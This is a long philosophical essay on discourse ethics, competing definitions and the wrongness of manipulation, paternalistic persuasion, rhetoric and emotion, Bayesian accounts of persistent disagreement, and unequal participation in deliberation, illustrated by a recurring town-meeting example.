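Habermas claimed that people who argue already accept the rules of discourse, rather than recommending the rules as ideals of his own. He used performative contradictions to show which rules those are. The standard example, from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, but the speaker contradicts himself because in asserting that it is raining he presents himself as believing it. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* explains that this contradiction is between what someone claims and what he must take for granted in order to claim it, whereas an ordinary contradiction is between two claims.

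Now imagine that the chair of the meeting announces, "We have proved that the closure is right, and we did it by locking out everyone who might have refuted us." He could truthfully say that his side had won the vote. He cannot sensibly say that it had proved anything. Habermas's argument generalises from cases of this kind, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who argues for a claim presents it as deserving acceptance because of the reasons for it.
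2. He can do so only if he assumes that reasons will decide the matter. If his listeners agree because he has deceived or frightened them, or has kept a good objection out of their hearing, their agreement is no sign that his reasons are good.
3. So he has to assume that the discussion excludes nobody with something relevant to add, that all have an equal chance to contribute, that speakers mean what they say, and that nobody coerces them.
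4. Anyone who argues against these assumptions wants others to accept his conclusion because of his reasons, so he makes the same assumptions himself.
5. People in every society argue, and they have no other practice that does the same work, so nobody can escape the assumptions by giving up argument altogether.

Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel drew a stronger conclusion. In an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he argues that ethics has an "ultimate justification" because anyone who demands a proof of the basic rules already relies on them in doing so. Habermas came to think that the test identifies the rules but does not justify them, and that no moral norm follows directly from them. He also regarded his account of the rules as open to correction.

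The argument supports some of the rules better than others. It is very plausible that a person cannot claim to convince people while lying to or threatening them. The rule about who may take part has weaker support. Engineers who argue over a bridge seem to assume that nobody with relevant knowledge is missing, but not that everyone in the country may join in. Alexy's rule admits anyone who can speak and act, while Habermas's 1998 list forbids only the exclusion of people who "could make a relevant contribution". The later version is easier to defend, but it requires somebody to decide what is relevant, and a hurried council may dismiss a shopkeeper's worries as irrelevant. The case for wide inclusion is strongest when the topic is a norm, because everyone who will live under it knows something about how it would affect them.

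Even if the argument succeeds, it binds people only while they argue. When Polemarchus told Socrates that nobody could persuade men who refused to listen, he declined to listen without arguing against it, so he did not contradict himself. A council could also follow the rules throughout a debate and ban leaflets the next day. Habermas accepts this limit. He says that the rules create duties of argument, not moral duties, and that the ban on coercion applies only to the discussion itself.

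Apel answers people who say that one must first decide to be reasonable by distinguishing whether anyone obeys a norm from whether the norm is valid. The distinction is sound, but it gives Polemarchus no reason to listen, and neither does the appeal to the lack of alternatives in step 5. He argues with his friends, as everyone does, but he can still bully a man he meets on the road, because needing to argue with some people does not mean he needs to argue with Socrates that evening.

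(U) is less well supported than the rules. In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive it from the rules of discourse and a thin idea of what it means to justify a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that almost nobody thinks the derivation works, and names only William Rehg, among Habermas's followers, as a possible exception. An equal right to speak does not by itself give everyone's interests equal weight. Imagine that the townspeople debate by all the rules and conclude that the street should be run in whatever way makes the town richest. They could do this without silencing anyone and still not have asked whether each person could accept the consequences. To reach (U), one has to add that a norm must be justifiable to each person in view of what it does to her, which already seems to be a moral idea.

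Habermas denied that he was arguing in a circle, since the rules of argument are not themselves moral. That answers the objection about the rules, but the moral content may still have come in with the idea of justification. Seyla Benhabib, who was broadly sympathetic, thought he should openly admit moral premises, which she named as universal respect and "egalitarian reciprocity". He moved some way toward her view, and by 1998 he was calling (U) a proposal he had reached "abductively", that is, as the best available explanation of how people can still settle moral disputes once they no longer share a religion or a tradition. He said that it also needed support from a theory of how societies become modern.

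Amy Allen objects to that support, arguing that Habermas's history presents European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. Habermas had seen the danger himself. In 1988 he wrote that defenders of such a principle must show that it is more than the prejudice of the "adult, white, well-educated, western male of today".

Someone who rejects (U) can still accept much of what Habermas says about free assent. She can agree that the shopkeeper's assent is free when it rests on reasons alone, and that exclusion, deceit and threats undermine that freedom. But she would need another way to decide which norms are right.

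### A standard that no meeting meets

If free assent required an ideal speech situation, it might seem that nobody had ever given it, because real meetings fall short of that ideal. A town meeting may have to end at ten so that the caretaker can lock up. One resident may be at home with a sick child, half the hall may not have read the figures, and people may listen more closely to the mayor than to a newcomer.

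The phrase encouraged this objection because it sounds like a place people might reach one day. Critics accused both Habermas and Apel of utopianism, and Apel wrote his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's volume largely to answer them. Habermas came to emphasize what speakers assume. In 1988 he described discourse as resting on "idealized, partly counterfactual presuppositions" that people do in fact make when they argue. People may act on a presupposition even if it is counterfactual, or contrary to fact. By 1998 Habermas was presenting inclusion, equal chances to speak, sincerity and freedom from coercion as the most important things anyone who argues has to presuppose.

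The shopkeeper knows that some of her neighbours made up their minds weeks ago, but when she gives her reasons, she treats them as people who might listen. If she gave up that assumption completely, she would stop arguing and start counting votes. So even when the assumption is partly false, it leads people to answer objections and to feel embarrassed when caught in a lie. Habermas calls this the "factual force of counterfactual presuppositions".

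A speaker who asks for agreement on the strength of his reasons gives his listeners something to hold him to, even if a sceptic could call this assumption an illusion that people happen to need. Gamblers may also have to assume that they have a chance, but their assumption is private and gives them no claim on the casino. If the mayor presents figures and then refuses to say where they came from, the shopkeeper can object that he asked her to judge them and is now preventing her from doing it, even if she has never seen a perfect discussion.

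The rule against coercion forbids only force that keeps people from speaking or questioning. A ban on leaflets therefore breaks the rule, but forcing people to attend an event where both sides speak does not, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

The ideal also helps keep agreements open to correction. If the florist missed the meeting and a week later raises a point nobody had considered, the others have a reason to look at the rule again, because in agreeing to it they claimed to take everyone concerned into account. Apel uses Kant's term "regulative idea" for the ideal, meaning that it guides people's efforts although they never fully achieve it. He adds that responsible politicians cannot meanwhile stop enforcing the law or defending the state, since they have to deal with people who are not trying to reach an understanding.

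The standard helps less when people have to choose between imperfect arrangements. One town might admit all its residents to a meeting and give each of them thirty seconds. Another might let twelve residents talk for a whole day. The first meeting is more inclusive, while the second leaves time to answer objections. An ideal discussion would have no limit on participants or time, so it does not show which to limit first.

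## Manipulation, between argument and coercion

Habermas's rules of discourse forbid lies and threats, but people often get their way without either. A man might, for example, nag a shopkeeper until she supports closing the main street. Some days he flatters her public spirit. On others he says he had thought better of her, or truthfully mentions that every other trader has signed his petition. He has told her nothing false and has not threatened to harm her, but he has given her little reason to think the closure is a good idea. Many people would call at least some of this manipulation.

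Not every influence between coercion and rational persuasion is manipulation, however. A man who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, although the suit is poor evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day. Few people would say he is manipulating the panel. Philosophers disagree about what separates him from the man at the counter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their answers into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

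### Getting round reason

Ordinary manipulators rarely bypass other people's reasoning. A shopkeeper who gives in to a manipulator's reproach has thought about it, and it would not have moved her otherwise. The idea that manipulators bypass reasoning better fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it. If such advertising worked that well, a message too brief to notice could send cinema-goers out for a drink without their having thought about it, and that would clearly be manipulation.

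*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. They conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He has manipulated them without bypassing their reasoning, because his plan depends on their drawing that conclusion.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits a surgeon who chooses his words for their effect. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, though both statements report the same fact. A patient may know that the surgeon is advising her without suspecting that his wording is influencing her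 decision.

Manipulation can be open. Nagging and guilt trips are easy to notice, and a woman can say "You're trying to make me feel guilty" and still feel guilty. Radim Belohrad thinks a manipulator's real intentions always differ from the ones he displays. That is true of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while he ruins him, but a teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides neither his aim nor his method.

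Joseph Raz's account of manipulation does not require secrecy. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that manipulators bring non-rational influences into someone's thinking, which would cover nagging. Unfortunately, it would also cover a persuader's good suit and a photograph of a diseased lung that a health ministry shows to smokers who already know the risks. Fear may be a reasonable response to lung disease, but excluding the photograph for that reason requires a way to tell reasonable appeals to feeling from unreasonable ones, which is close to what the definition was meant to provide.

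### Trickery

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a way to identify manipulation. He argued that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on things that matter less to the choice. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs, groundless suspicions and irrational emotions. On this view, deception is one form of manipulation among several.

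This account sensibly separates manipulative appeals to emotion from legitimate ones. Suppose a neighbour tells the shopkeeper how a van knocked down his daughter outside the shop. If vans often come close to hitting children there, the shopkeeper's alarm suits the danger, and he has not manipulated her. But if he knows that the driver had a heart attack and that nothing similar had happened in forty years, he is manipulating her by trying to make her more afraid of the street than she should be.

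Noggle judged a state faulty by the influencer's own standards. So did Claudia Mills, who described manipulators as disguising reasons they know to be bad as good ones. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. The choice matters if the neighbour sincerely but wrongly believes that the street is deadly. By an objective standard he may have manipulated the shopkeeper, but by Noggle's he is only mistaken. The shopkeeper would probably also see it as a mistake if she found out. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state must typically or probably be against the person's interests. On her view, a friend who exaggerates the risks of smoking to make a smoker quit may not have manipulated him, though the smoker could still complain of manipulation.

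Peer pressure is harder to explain as trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a man, Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and finds one in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in to keep his place. Taylor fully understands his situation and has good reason to care about his rent, so the pressure can work without anyone giving him a false belief or a misplaced emotion.

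### Pressure

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not disastrous. They class such cases as manipulation and place them between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

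The idea fits Taylor's housemates and the man at the counter. It also makes the boundary with coercion a matter of degree, since a friend who threatens to sulk and a robber who threatens to shoot differ mainly in how hard they are to refuse. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that an incentive becomes coercive when it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist it. But Iago can deceive Othello without pressuring him, and the surgeon can manipulate a patient just by choosing which of two percentages to give. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

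### What trickery and pressure have in common

One solution is to join the two accounts with "or". Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a person's supposed weakness. Such a definition covers many more cases than either half alone, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things.

Noggle argued in a 2025 book that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes. A person who falls for a trick adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while a person who yields to pressure acts against her better judgement. This account fits a dieter whose host keeps pressing cake on him, but it fits Taylor less well, because he may decide after careful thought that a cheap room is worth a few drinks.

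Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, held that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In his view, she still uses her judgement. The man at the counter relies on the shopkeeper's ability to see that agreeing will end his visits, and he wants her to vote on that ground instead of on the merits of the closure. Even if the closure is a good idea, he has got her to support it for a bad reason. Renzo's account therefore covers nagging as well as invented figures, and explains why a good result does not excuse the manipulator.

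Defining manipulation as interference with a person's response to her reasons leaves open which reasons count. The closure may be bad for the shopkeeper's trade but good for the children who walk past. If the man makes her feel guilty about opposing it, he may draw her away from reasons of self-interest and towards moral ones. Whether this is interference depends on which reasons she should have followed.

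Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences can only be more or less similar to clear cases of manipulation, for instance in being hidden or exploiting a vulnerability. This would explain why each definition fits some cases and misses others, but it gives little help with disputed cases.

Tactics that change the situation rather than anyone's state of mind complicate the search further. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes an example from Rudinow in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man who has quarrelled with his wife. He climbs a water tower, and the police talk him down and bring him back to the clinic, which then admits him. He has fooled the police, but the admitting officer, whom he had told of his plan, knows what he is doing and no longer has a workable alternative. Politicians who redraw electoral districts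 do something similar, as does a chairperson who arranges a series of votes so that his preferred option wins. At a town meeting, such a chairperson might distort the decision without changing anyone's opinion of the street or making anyone's assent less free.

### Four test cases

The accounts differ on whether four cases are manipulation. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation tells her that 90 per cent survive it. A health ministry shows diseased lungs to smokers who know the risks. A mother tells her grown son, who has done nothing wrong, that after all her sacrifices he might at least come home for Christmas. Gorin's candidate quotes scripture that he does not believe.

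| Manipulation as | Surgeon's "90% survive" | Graphic anti-smoking advertisement | Guilt trip | Feigned faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery | Only if he thinks the wording will make her misjudge the risk | No, if the fear suits the danger | Yes, if she knows he has no cause for guilt | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
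| Trickery or pressure | Same as for trickery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with reasons | Yes, if he wants the wording to decide the matter | No, if it helps smokers act on what they know | Yes, if she wants guilt to outweigh his better reasons | Yes |

The accounts disagree most about the case of the surgeon. One surgeon might say "survive" because he thinks talk of death frightens patients out of operations they need, while another might say it to fill his operating list. They use the same words, but on the trickery account only the second is likely to have manipulated the patient.

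The surgeon's choice of words is a nudge, a term that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced for subtle influences that steer people towards better choices without forcing them. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level also nudges his customers. Some defenders argue that such influence cannot be manipulative because it is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a man on a crowded train cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door. The surgeon could also give both figures to help the patient see that they mean the same thing.

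Nudges leave people free to choose otherwise, which is an important difference from a ban. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that nudgers think people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons. But a patient who has not noticed the effect of the wording cannot allow for it, even though she is free to refuse the operation.

Gorin describes a doctor who uses framing to steer a patient away from what she wants. She is ninety and insists on a scarce treatment that he has already decided not to give her. To avoid hurting her, he tells her truthfully that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, and she "refuses". If he had said that 90 per cent survive, she would have kept demanding it. She cares above all about prolonging her life, and his true statement led her to decide against that aim.

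### Must a manipulator intend to manipulate?

Most of these definitions describe something the manipulator is trying to do. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that he wants his way and is reckless about how he gets it, even if he is unaware of wanting it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously want this, but it seems fair to say that she is manipulating them.

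Klenk argues that the other accounts are wrong about what manipulators have in common. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their method helps the other person see her reasons. A persuader wants her to change her mind because she sees reasons to, while a manipulator uses whatever method works best. He may give her a good argument, but he would sulk just as readily if that worked better.

Klenk turns this into two conditions and says that an influencer manipulates if he violates either:

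- If the method had not revealed reasons to the other person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method he chose does reveal reasons to her.

A method reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to recognise and respond to the reasons she has. Pictures and displays of feeling can do this as well as arguments can. By these conditions, the health ministry does not manipulate smokers if it chose its photographs to help them understand the danger. It does manipulate them if it tested a hundred images and kept whichever made the most people quit, without caring why.

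The first condition is partly right, but it also applies to people whose listeners have little to complain about. Suppose the man who supports the closure gives the shopkeeper accurate sales figures only because he has found that figures work on shopkeepers. She checks them and changes her mind. On Klenk's account he has manipulated her, and Klenk accepts this result in a similar case, where a politician makes good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment. It seems better to criticise the man's attitude and still say that the shopkeeper agreed freely. The second condition, taken literally, applies even to a well-meaning friend who misremembers the figures on smoking, since wrong figures may reveal no reasons however much he cares.

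Gorin also thinks that people can manipulate with nothing but good reasons. In one of his examples, a man spends two months giving a woman sound advice so that she will later believe an outrageous lie. He has to leave the country before he can tell it, but Gorin says that he was manipulating her throughout. A defender of the trickery account could call the whole plan a deception, because she was wrong all along about why he was helping her. The shopkeeper with the sales figures, however, need not be wrong about anything, since she may know that the man in her case only wants her vote.

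Klenk's emphasis on carelessness is more useful where nobody planned the influence. People who sulk or turn on the charm often just want something badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that software raises the same issue. An algorithm may test different layouts and notifications on a website's users and keep whichever ones increase purchases or votes for a candidate. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that a machine can manipulate only in a looser sense. Another option is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such influence, which has the advantage of identifying someone who could have acted differently. Whether anyone intended the influence may matter little to the user, since a false impression misleads her either way.

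### Why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is

Manipulation often harms people, but harm can't fully explain why it is wrong. A smoker who quits because his friend invented a frightening diagnosis is better off, but he may still feel that his friend has wronged him.

Many philosophers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave the choice to the other person and depend on her making it. She adds that manipulation is common in valuable parts of life, such as courtship, and that an autonomous person would not necessarily reject it. Someone with false information does still choose, as Buss says, but she is less able to achieve the aims she has chosen for herself, which is a loss of autonomy in an ordinary sense.

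Mills thought that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" for getting a result. Renzo develops the idea by arguing that the manipulator makes another person's capacity to choose serve the manipulator's own ends. The friend who invents the diagnosis wants something good for the smoker, but does not treat him as free to decide whether to pursue it. Manipulation also spoils agreement as a threat does, because guilt can win votes for bad proposals as easily as for good ones.

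Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. This is plausible for Iago's lies, but it is harder to name the right that a teenager infringes by nagging for a phone, unless we invent one for the purpose.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing where he has hidden a bomb seems justified. So does someone who plays on a friend's feelings to stop her going back to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave, though it would have been better to find another way. Manipulation in a theatre may need no excuse, because the audience has come to have its emotions worked on. Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel and others outweigh. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because it smooths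 so much of social life. But his examples of manipulation include soothing a person's insecurities to make conversation easier, which others would call tact.

In 2025 Sunstein proposed a legal right against manipulation, with applications ranging from social pressure to artificial intelligence. One of his targets is "sludge", making something needlessly difficult so that people will not do it, as when a company hides the way to cancel a subscription. He thinks an approximate definition that picks out the forms of manipulation a government should regulate is enough for the law. This seems sensible, since a court can recognise an obstructive cancellation page without deciding whether manipulation is trickery or pressure.

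Such a right could still do damage if officials inferred manipulation from choices they thought foolish. Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who in her view showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. If the town rejects the closure, the closure's supporters may want to say that someone manipulated the traders. They would need evidence of what someone did to the traders, because the vote alone doesn't prove manipulation.

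### When giving reasons wrongs someone

Offering reasons can look blameless by comparison. Cholbi (2016) observes that Mill ruled out compulsion and control as ways of getting people to act for their own good, but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents, and that deciding not to try can be an insult.

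Galley imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner for coffee on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. Rebecca, the waitress, is pregnant and tells him she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David would like to show her the evidence from his lecture, but he decides she is incapable of weighing it and says nothing. According to Galley, David treats her paternalistically even though he does not interfere with her, because he bases his decision on his low opinion of her judgement. He should assume that she has made an error, perhaps by relying on poor sources, rather than that she cannot reason about vaccines. Galley does not object if David keeps quiet only because he is tired or wants to drink his coffee in peace.

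Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can itself be paternalistic. In his main example, Peter's daughter Claire has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Peter does not trust her to weigh the options properly. That same evening he presents her with salary statistics, placement figures and testimonials, makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and is not open to her persuading him otherwise. Tsai thinks Peter wrongs her because he acts out of distrust, lets her see it, and intrudes before she has had a chance to work through the question herself. The figures may all be accurate, and she remains free to choose philosophy, but she can no longer reach the decision on her own.

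Galley replies that the fault lies in how Peter tries to persuade her. He brings too much material too soon, with too much certainty, and will not listen. He could have mentioned one article she might have missed, admitted that the decision was hers, and been willing to hear her reasons. Galley adds that some distrust is unavoidable, since nobody would try to persuade someone they completely trusted to get the matter right alone.

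This is a good defence of persuasion in general, but it does not cover everything that worries people about Peter. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a comment on Tsai's article, agrees with him that giving reasons can wrong someone, but locates the wrong in acting against that person's will. Suppose Claire has asked her father not to discuss the choice until she has made it. If he brings her the article anyway, he wrongs her however modestly he offers it. Bondy (2024) suggests that rational persuasion, if it is paternalistic at all, is paternalistic in a special sense, because it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own understanding. That description fits better if Claire's father wants her to be well informed than if he wants her to become a lawyer.

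Politics adds a further difficulty because people often hold political beliefs partly for personal reasons. The shopkeeper may oppose the closure because her father did and because the other traders are her friends, yet pride herself on having thought it through. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that anyone trying to change such a belief has three options, each disrespectful on its face. The persuader can ignore her personal reasons, which is insensitive. He can tell her that she is only being loyal to her father, which is uncivil. Or he can work on her loyalties without mentioning them, which is manipulative. Marshall still favours persuasion. He thinks a person's informed consent can remove the disrespect, while good consequences may justify it but still leave the persuader with something to apologise for.

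Consent is easier to find at a town meeting than at a shop counter, since people who come to a meeting can expect to hear arguments they dislike. Claire may refuse advice about her career, even if she then chooses badly, because the career is hers to decide. The shopkeeper's vote, however, will help decide what her neighbours may do, so they have some claim to a hearing before she casts it, though not to follow her home with their reasons.

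## Rhetoric, emotion and unequal speakers

A person can present a good case correctly at a town meeting and still persuade no one. Habermas thought that in an ideal discussion only the better argument would decide the outcome, and two groups of critics think this leaves out too much. Defenders of rhetoric say that people also judge by what they feel and whom they trust, and are often right to. Other critics, many of them feminists, say that a discussion open to everyone still favours people who already have the education, confidence and standing to do well in it.

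### Conviction without knowledge

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, says that he teaches persuasion, and Socrates gets him to agree that there are two kinds. A teacher of arithmetic persuades his pupils by giving them knowledge. A speaker in a law court has too little time to teach a crowd what justice is, so he gives them belief without knowledge. Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. Socrates calls rhetoric a knack for pleasing people, like pastry-making. He says that a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a pastry cook before a jury of children over who knew more about food.

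Gorgias's patients complicate the charge that rhetoric produces belief without knowledge. They did not know enough medicine to judge the operation, and a longer lecture from the doctor would hardly have changed that, but they may have had good grounds for trusting him. Most people who vote on a street closure are in a similar position, since few can check a traffic survey. It seems fairer to ask whether a speaker gives his listeners good grounds for their beliefs, even if those grounds fall short of knowledge.

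Gormley explains in *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn* that for Aristotle, rhetoric deals with matters that could go either way, where people have to decide without proof. In Aristotle's account, speakers persuade through argument, character and emotion. He called argument the "body" of persuasion, and by argument he mainly meant reasoning that starts from something the audience already believes.

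Character matters because listeners who cannot check everything have to decide whom to believe. Aristotle thought they trust a speaker who seems to have good judgement, to be honest and to wish them well. But he wanted the speech itself to show these qualities, not just the speaker's reputation. When an interviewer asked Anthony Scaramucci, then White House communications director, whether he would give accurate information, he replied that he hardly needed to answer, because that was the kind of person he was. Someone arguing for a street closure at a public meeting would come closer to Aristotle's standard if she acknowledged that one shop lost money when another town tried it.

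Emotion matters because angry or frightened people judge differently from calm ones. Aristotle complained that earlier handbooks taught speakers to stir up anger, envy or pity that had nothing to do with the case. He compared this to bending a ruler before measuring with it. The comparison does not rule out relevant feelings, and a person who felt nothing on hearing of an injured child would probably misjudge how much the injury mattered.

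Aristotle answers Plato only in part. He shows that rhetoric can give people grounds for a judgement, but he admits that a dishonest speaker can use every technique an honest one uses. He says a speaker's intention makes him a sophist, but the audience cannot see that intention.

### Speaking to people's judgement

The political theorist Bryan Garsten defended rhetoric in *Saving Persuasion* (2006). He argued that Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant feared orators so much that they asked citizens to hand over part of their judgement to a sovereign or to a supposedly common standpoint. Garsten thought this asked citizens to give up too much. In his view, people often judge best when they draw on their own experience and attachments, so a speaker who wants to engage their judgement has to begin with what the particular audience believes and cares about. He also insisted that listeners play an active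 part in being persuaded, and that a man who says "Alright, you have persuaded me" is describing "something he has done" (quoted in Gormley).

Habermas wanted a consensus in which the same reasons convince everyone in the same way. Garsten allows a speaker to talk to the traders about deliveries and to the parents about the crossing, so that each group may agree for its own reasons. The speaker could abuse this freedom by telling the traders that the closure will bring crowds and the residents that it will bring quiet. Garsten recognised that speakers may manipulate an audience or merely pander to it. A public meeting gives some protection, because each group hears what the speaker tells the other.

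An audience still needs a way to tell when an emotional appeal informs its judgement and when it displaces it. Aristotle's bent ruler suggests one condition. Another comes from Eugene Garver, a scholar of Aristotle whom Gormley quotes, who says that nobody can prove something to a person who does not realise that he is doing so. Together they give a test. An emotional appeal informs judgement if it meets both conditions:

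- The feeling responds to something true that bears on the decision, and is about as strong as the facts warrant.
- The speaker could tell the audience what he wants them to feel, and why, without spoiling the appeal.

Frederick Douglass combined denunciation with argument in a speech he gave in Rochester, New York, on 5 July 1852. He had escaped from slavery and was speaking to a mostly sympathetic white audience. He rejected advice to argue more and denounce less, and said that the times needed "scorching irony" and fire rather than light. He praised the founders of the United States for resisting oppression, then asked what their holiday could mean to a slave. He also said that he did not need to prove that slaves were human beings, but went on to prove it. He said that Virginia had seventy-two crimes for which a black man could be put to death, and that only two of them carried that penalty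 for a white man. Nobody passes such laws for cattle, so the slave owners' own laws treated slaves as responsible people.

Douglass wanted his audience to feel ashamed of celebrating liberty in a country that bought and sold people. The facts warranted the shame, and anyone could look up the laws of Virginia. He also said openly that he meant to rouse the nation's conscience, and this did not weaken the speech. His claim that no nation on earth was guilty of more shocking and bloody practices was less well supported. He did not compare nations, so a listener could share his outrage at slavery and still doubt the ranking.

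Gormley thinks that no principle will separate honest rhetoric from manipulation in hard cases, because a skilled deceiver can imitate an honest speaker. Judging the appeal rather than the speaker's motives avoids part of this difficulty. But it does not settle how much fear or anger the facts warrant, and people on opposite sides of a question will often disagree about that.

### Why the same evidence can divide people

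The effect of evidence, too, depends on what listeners already believe. In 2018 Christine Blasey Ford told a US Senate committee that Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had sexually assaulted her, and he denied it. Before they testified, 42 per cent of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Afterwards 22 per cent were unsure, while 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In *Change My View*, a paper written for a 2026 conference, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue that rational people can divide in this way.

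They use a Bayesian model, in which people hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and revise them by the rules of probability. In its simplest form, the evidence affects a conclusion only through an assumption in between. Two people agree on how the evidence bears on the assumption and how the assumption bears on the conclusion, but one of them starts out more confident of the assumption. After they have both seen the evidence:

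gap over the conclusion = (how much the assumption matters to the conclusion) × (remaining gap over the assumption)

Suppose a supporter of the closure and the shopkeeper agree that the closure has an 80 per cent chance of helping trade if most customers walk, and a 20 per cent chance if they do not. He is 80 per cent sure that most customers walk, and she is 20 per cent sure. He therefore gives the closure a 68 per cent chance of helping, and she gives it 32 per cent. Then someone counts customers for a day and gets a result that both think is twice as likely if most customers walk than if they do not. By the rules of probability, he should move to 73 per cent and she should move to 40. Neither has made a mistake, yet the gap between them has narrowed only from 36 points to 33. If an earlier conversation had made her 50 per cent sure that most customers walk, the same count would have taken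 her to 60 per cent and left a gap of 13 points.

In this simple model, both people move in the same direction, so it explains why disagreement lasts but not why people move further apart in opposite directions. Freeborn and colleagues rely on earlier work with more complicated networks of belief to explain that. If the mayor praises the closure, for example, a resident who thinks him honest will count this in its favour, but one who thinks a developer has bribed him may take it as a warning.

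If differing background assumptions keep people from agreeing, finding some agreement on those assumptions first should help. Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,051 debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. A language model forecast from the text of each conversation whether the poster would award a mark. A separate process, also using a language model, labelled the strategies in the replies, using ten categories, and the researchers tested whether these labels improved the forecast.

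Conceding a point was the best predictor of a changed mind (+0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39). Challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and deflecting (−0.48) were associated with failure to persuade. Emotional appeals and claims to authority made no detectable difference. Logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative coefficient (−0.16), but Freeborn and colleagues caution against giving this result much weight, because the label may cover replies that mention evidence without using it well.

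One poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job was better than an enjoyable one with low pay. A reply that began by telling him what was wrong with his thinking did not persuade him. The reply that persuaded him agreed that money matters a great deal up to a point, then argued that enjoying the work matters more beyond that point.

The results fit the theory but do not establish it. People checked few of the labels, and the analysis did not control for the topic or the length of a reply, so concessions may be more common where minds are easier to change. The posters had also come to a forum for changing minds. A persuasive reply may also be false. Two people who agree on a false assumption can reason correctly to a false conclusion, and a speaker can concede a point he thinks is wrong because he has read that concessions work. An honest concession, by contrast, tells the listener which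 part of her view the speaker accepts and lets her examine the rest.

### Who speaks and who is heard

Choosing good words helps people only if they get to speak and others listen. A 1990 article in The American Prospect reported the feminist worry that deliberation can hide subtle forms of control when it turns "I" into "we", and that listeners may hear "yes" from women who mean "no".

Lynn Sanders's *Against Deliberation* (1997) uses juries as its example of deliberation, because jurors are formally equal and have to talk until they decide. The studies it draws on found that men and people of higher social status spoke more and became foreperson more often. Sanders argues that better arguments would not fix this, because jurors pay less attention to some people than to others, and this prejudice rarely appears as a bad reason that someone could refute. She suggests that democrats should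 value testimony, in which people tell others their own perspective without first having to find common ground.

Later research supports part of her case. Feller examined recordings of 22 mock juries and found that women and people of colour were under-represented as leaders and met more resistance when they tried to lead. Mattei (1998) studied the 1990 Senate hearings on David Souter's Supreme Court nomination and found that women testified in noticeable numbers but got proportionally less time to speak than men. Speaking time is an imperfect measure of influence, but people who hardly speak have little chance to convince anyone.

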